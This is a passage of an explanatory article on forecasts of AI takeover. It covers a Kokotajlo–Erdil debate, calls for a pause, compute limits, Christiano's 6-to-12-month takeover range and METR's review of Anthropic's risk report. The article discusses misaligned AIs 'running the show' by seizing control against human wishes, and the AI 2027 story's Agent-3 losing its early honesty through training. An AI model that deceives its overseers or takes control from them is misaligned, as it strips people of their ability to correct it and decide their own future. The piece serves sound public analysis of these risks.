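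Erdil thought it was too early to pause. He and Kokotajlo agreed that America should stop antagonising China if a global treaty might be necessary. Tadepalli thought his argument about chips favoured rules to restrict computing power for experiments. If that computing power drives much of the progress, limiting it would slow AI more than METR's estimate suggests. The AI Futures Project had changed its model in August partly to estimate the effects of such limits.

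### New dates for a takeover

When Patel introduced the debate, he said that Kokotajlo believed AI was likely to kill everyone within a few years. Kokotajlo corrected him. He thought that, unless the AI companies slowed down substantially, people would probably lose control and misaligned AIs would be "running the show in a couple years", but he did not think that everyone would probably be dead by then.

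That is a rough date for a takeover, since it describes AI gaining control against human wishes. Counting from November 2026, it falls around the end of 2028, and humans in the story have lost most of their control by then. But it was a remark in an interview, and it depended on nobody slowing AI down. The November update forecasts a SAR and TED-AI, but AI Futures has not published a model or a range of dates for takeover, or given a new date for human extinction to replace the story's mid-2030.

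Mowshowitz lists several other dates that people confuse with one another. Humans could stop contributing to AI research, lose the ability to change the outcome, and see AIs openly take charge at different times. Death could come later still, or not at all. He thought it possible but unlikely that humanity would lose control in 2027.

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who helped develop the technique of training AIs on human feedback, was more worried about the next year. According to Mowshowitz, Christiano predicted very rapid progress and thought that AIs could take over within 6 to 12 months, between about May and November 2027. He called for a pause until alignment and security were much better. He was describing a possibility, so his range isn't comparable with a median. The start of that range comes before most of the AI Futures Project's methods predict a SAR. A takeover that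 soon would need either faster progress than those methods predict or AIs that could seize power before fully automating research.

METR was less alarmed about the AIs Anthropic already had. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the threshold Anthropic had set as an early warning. The low risk from July's models is weak evidence about the risk from models a year later if progress has doubled in speed.

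Kokotajlo and Erdil also disagreed about how AIs would treat people once AIs greatly outnumbered and outthought them. Patel says part of the dispute is over how much it matters that today's AIs mostly seem nice. In AI 2027 it matters very little, because further training wears down Agent-3's early honesty. If AIs' good behaviour survives that kind of training, one of the story's most important assumptions is wrong.

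Even then, an AI could be kind to people and still take control from them. Lifland thought a very faint concern for humans might be enough for an AI to keep them alive, but that it would have to care much more to let them keep making the important decisions. The niceness of today's AIs is therefore better evidence against the killing in the story than against the takeover.
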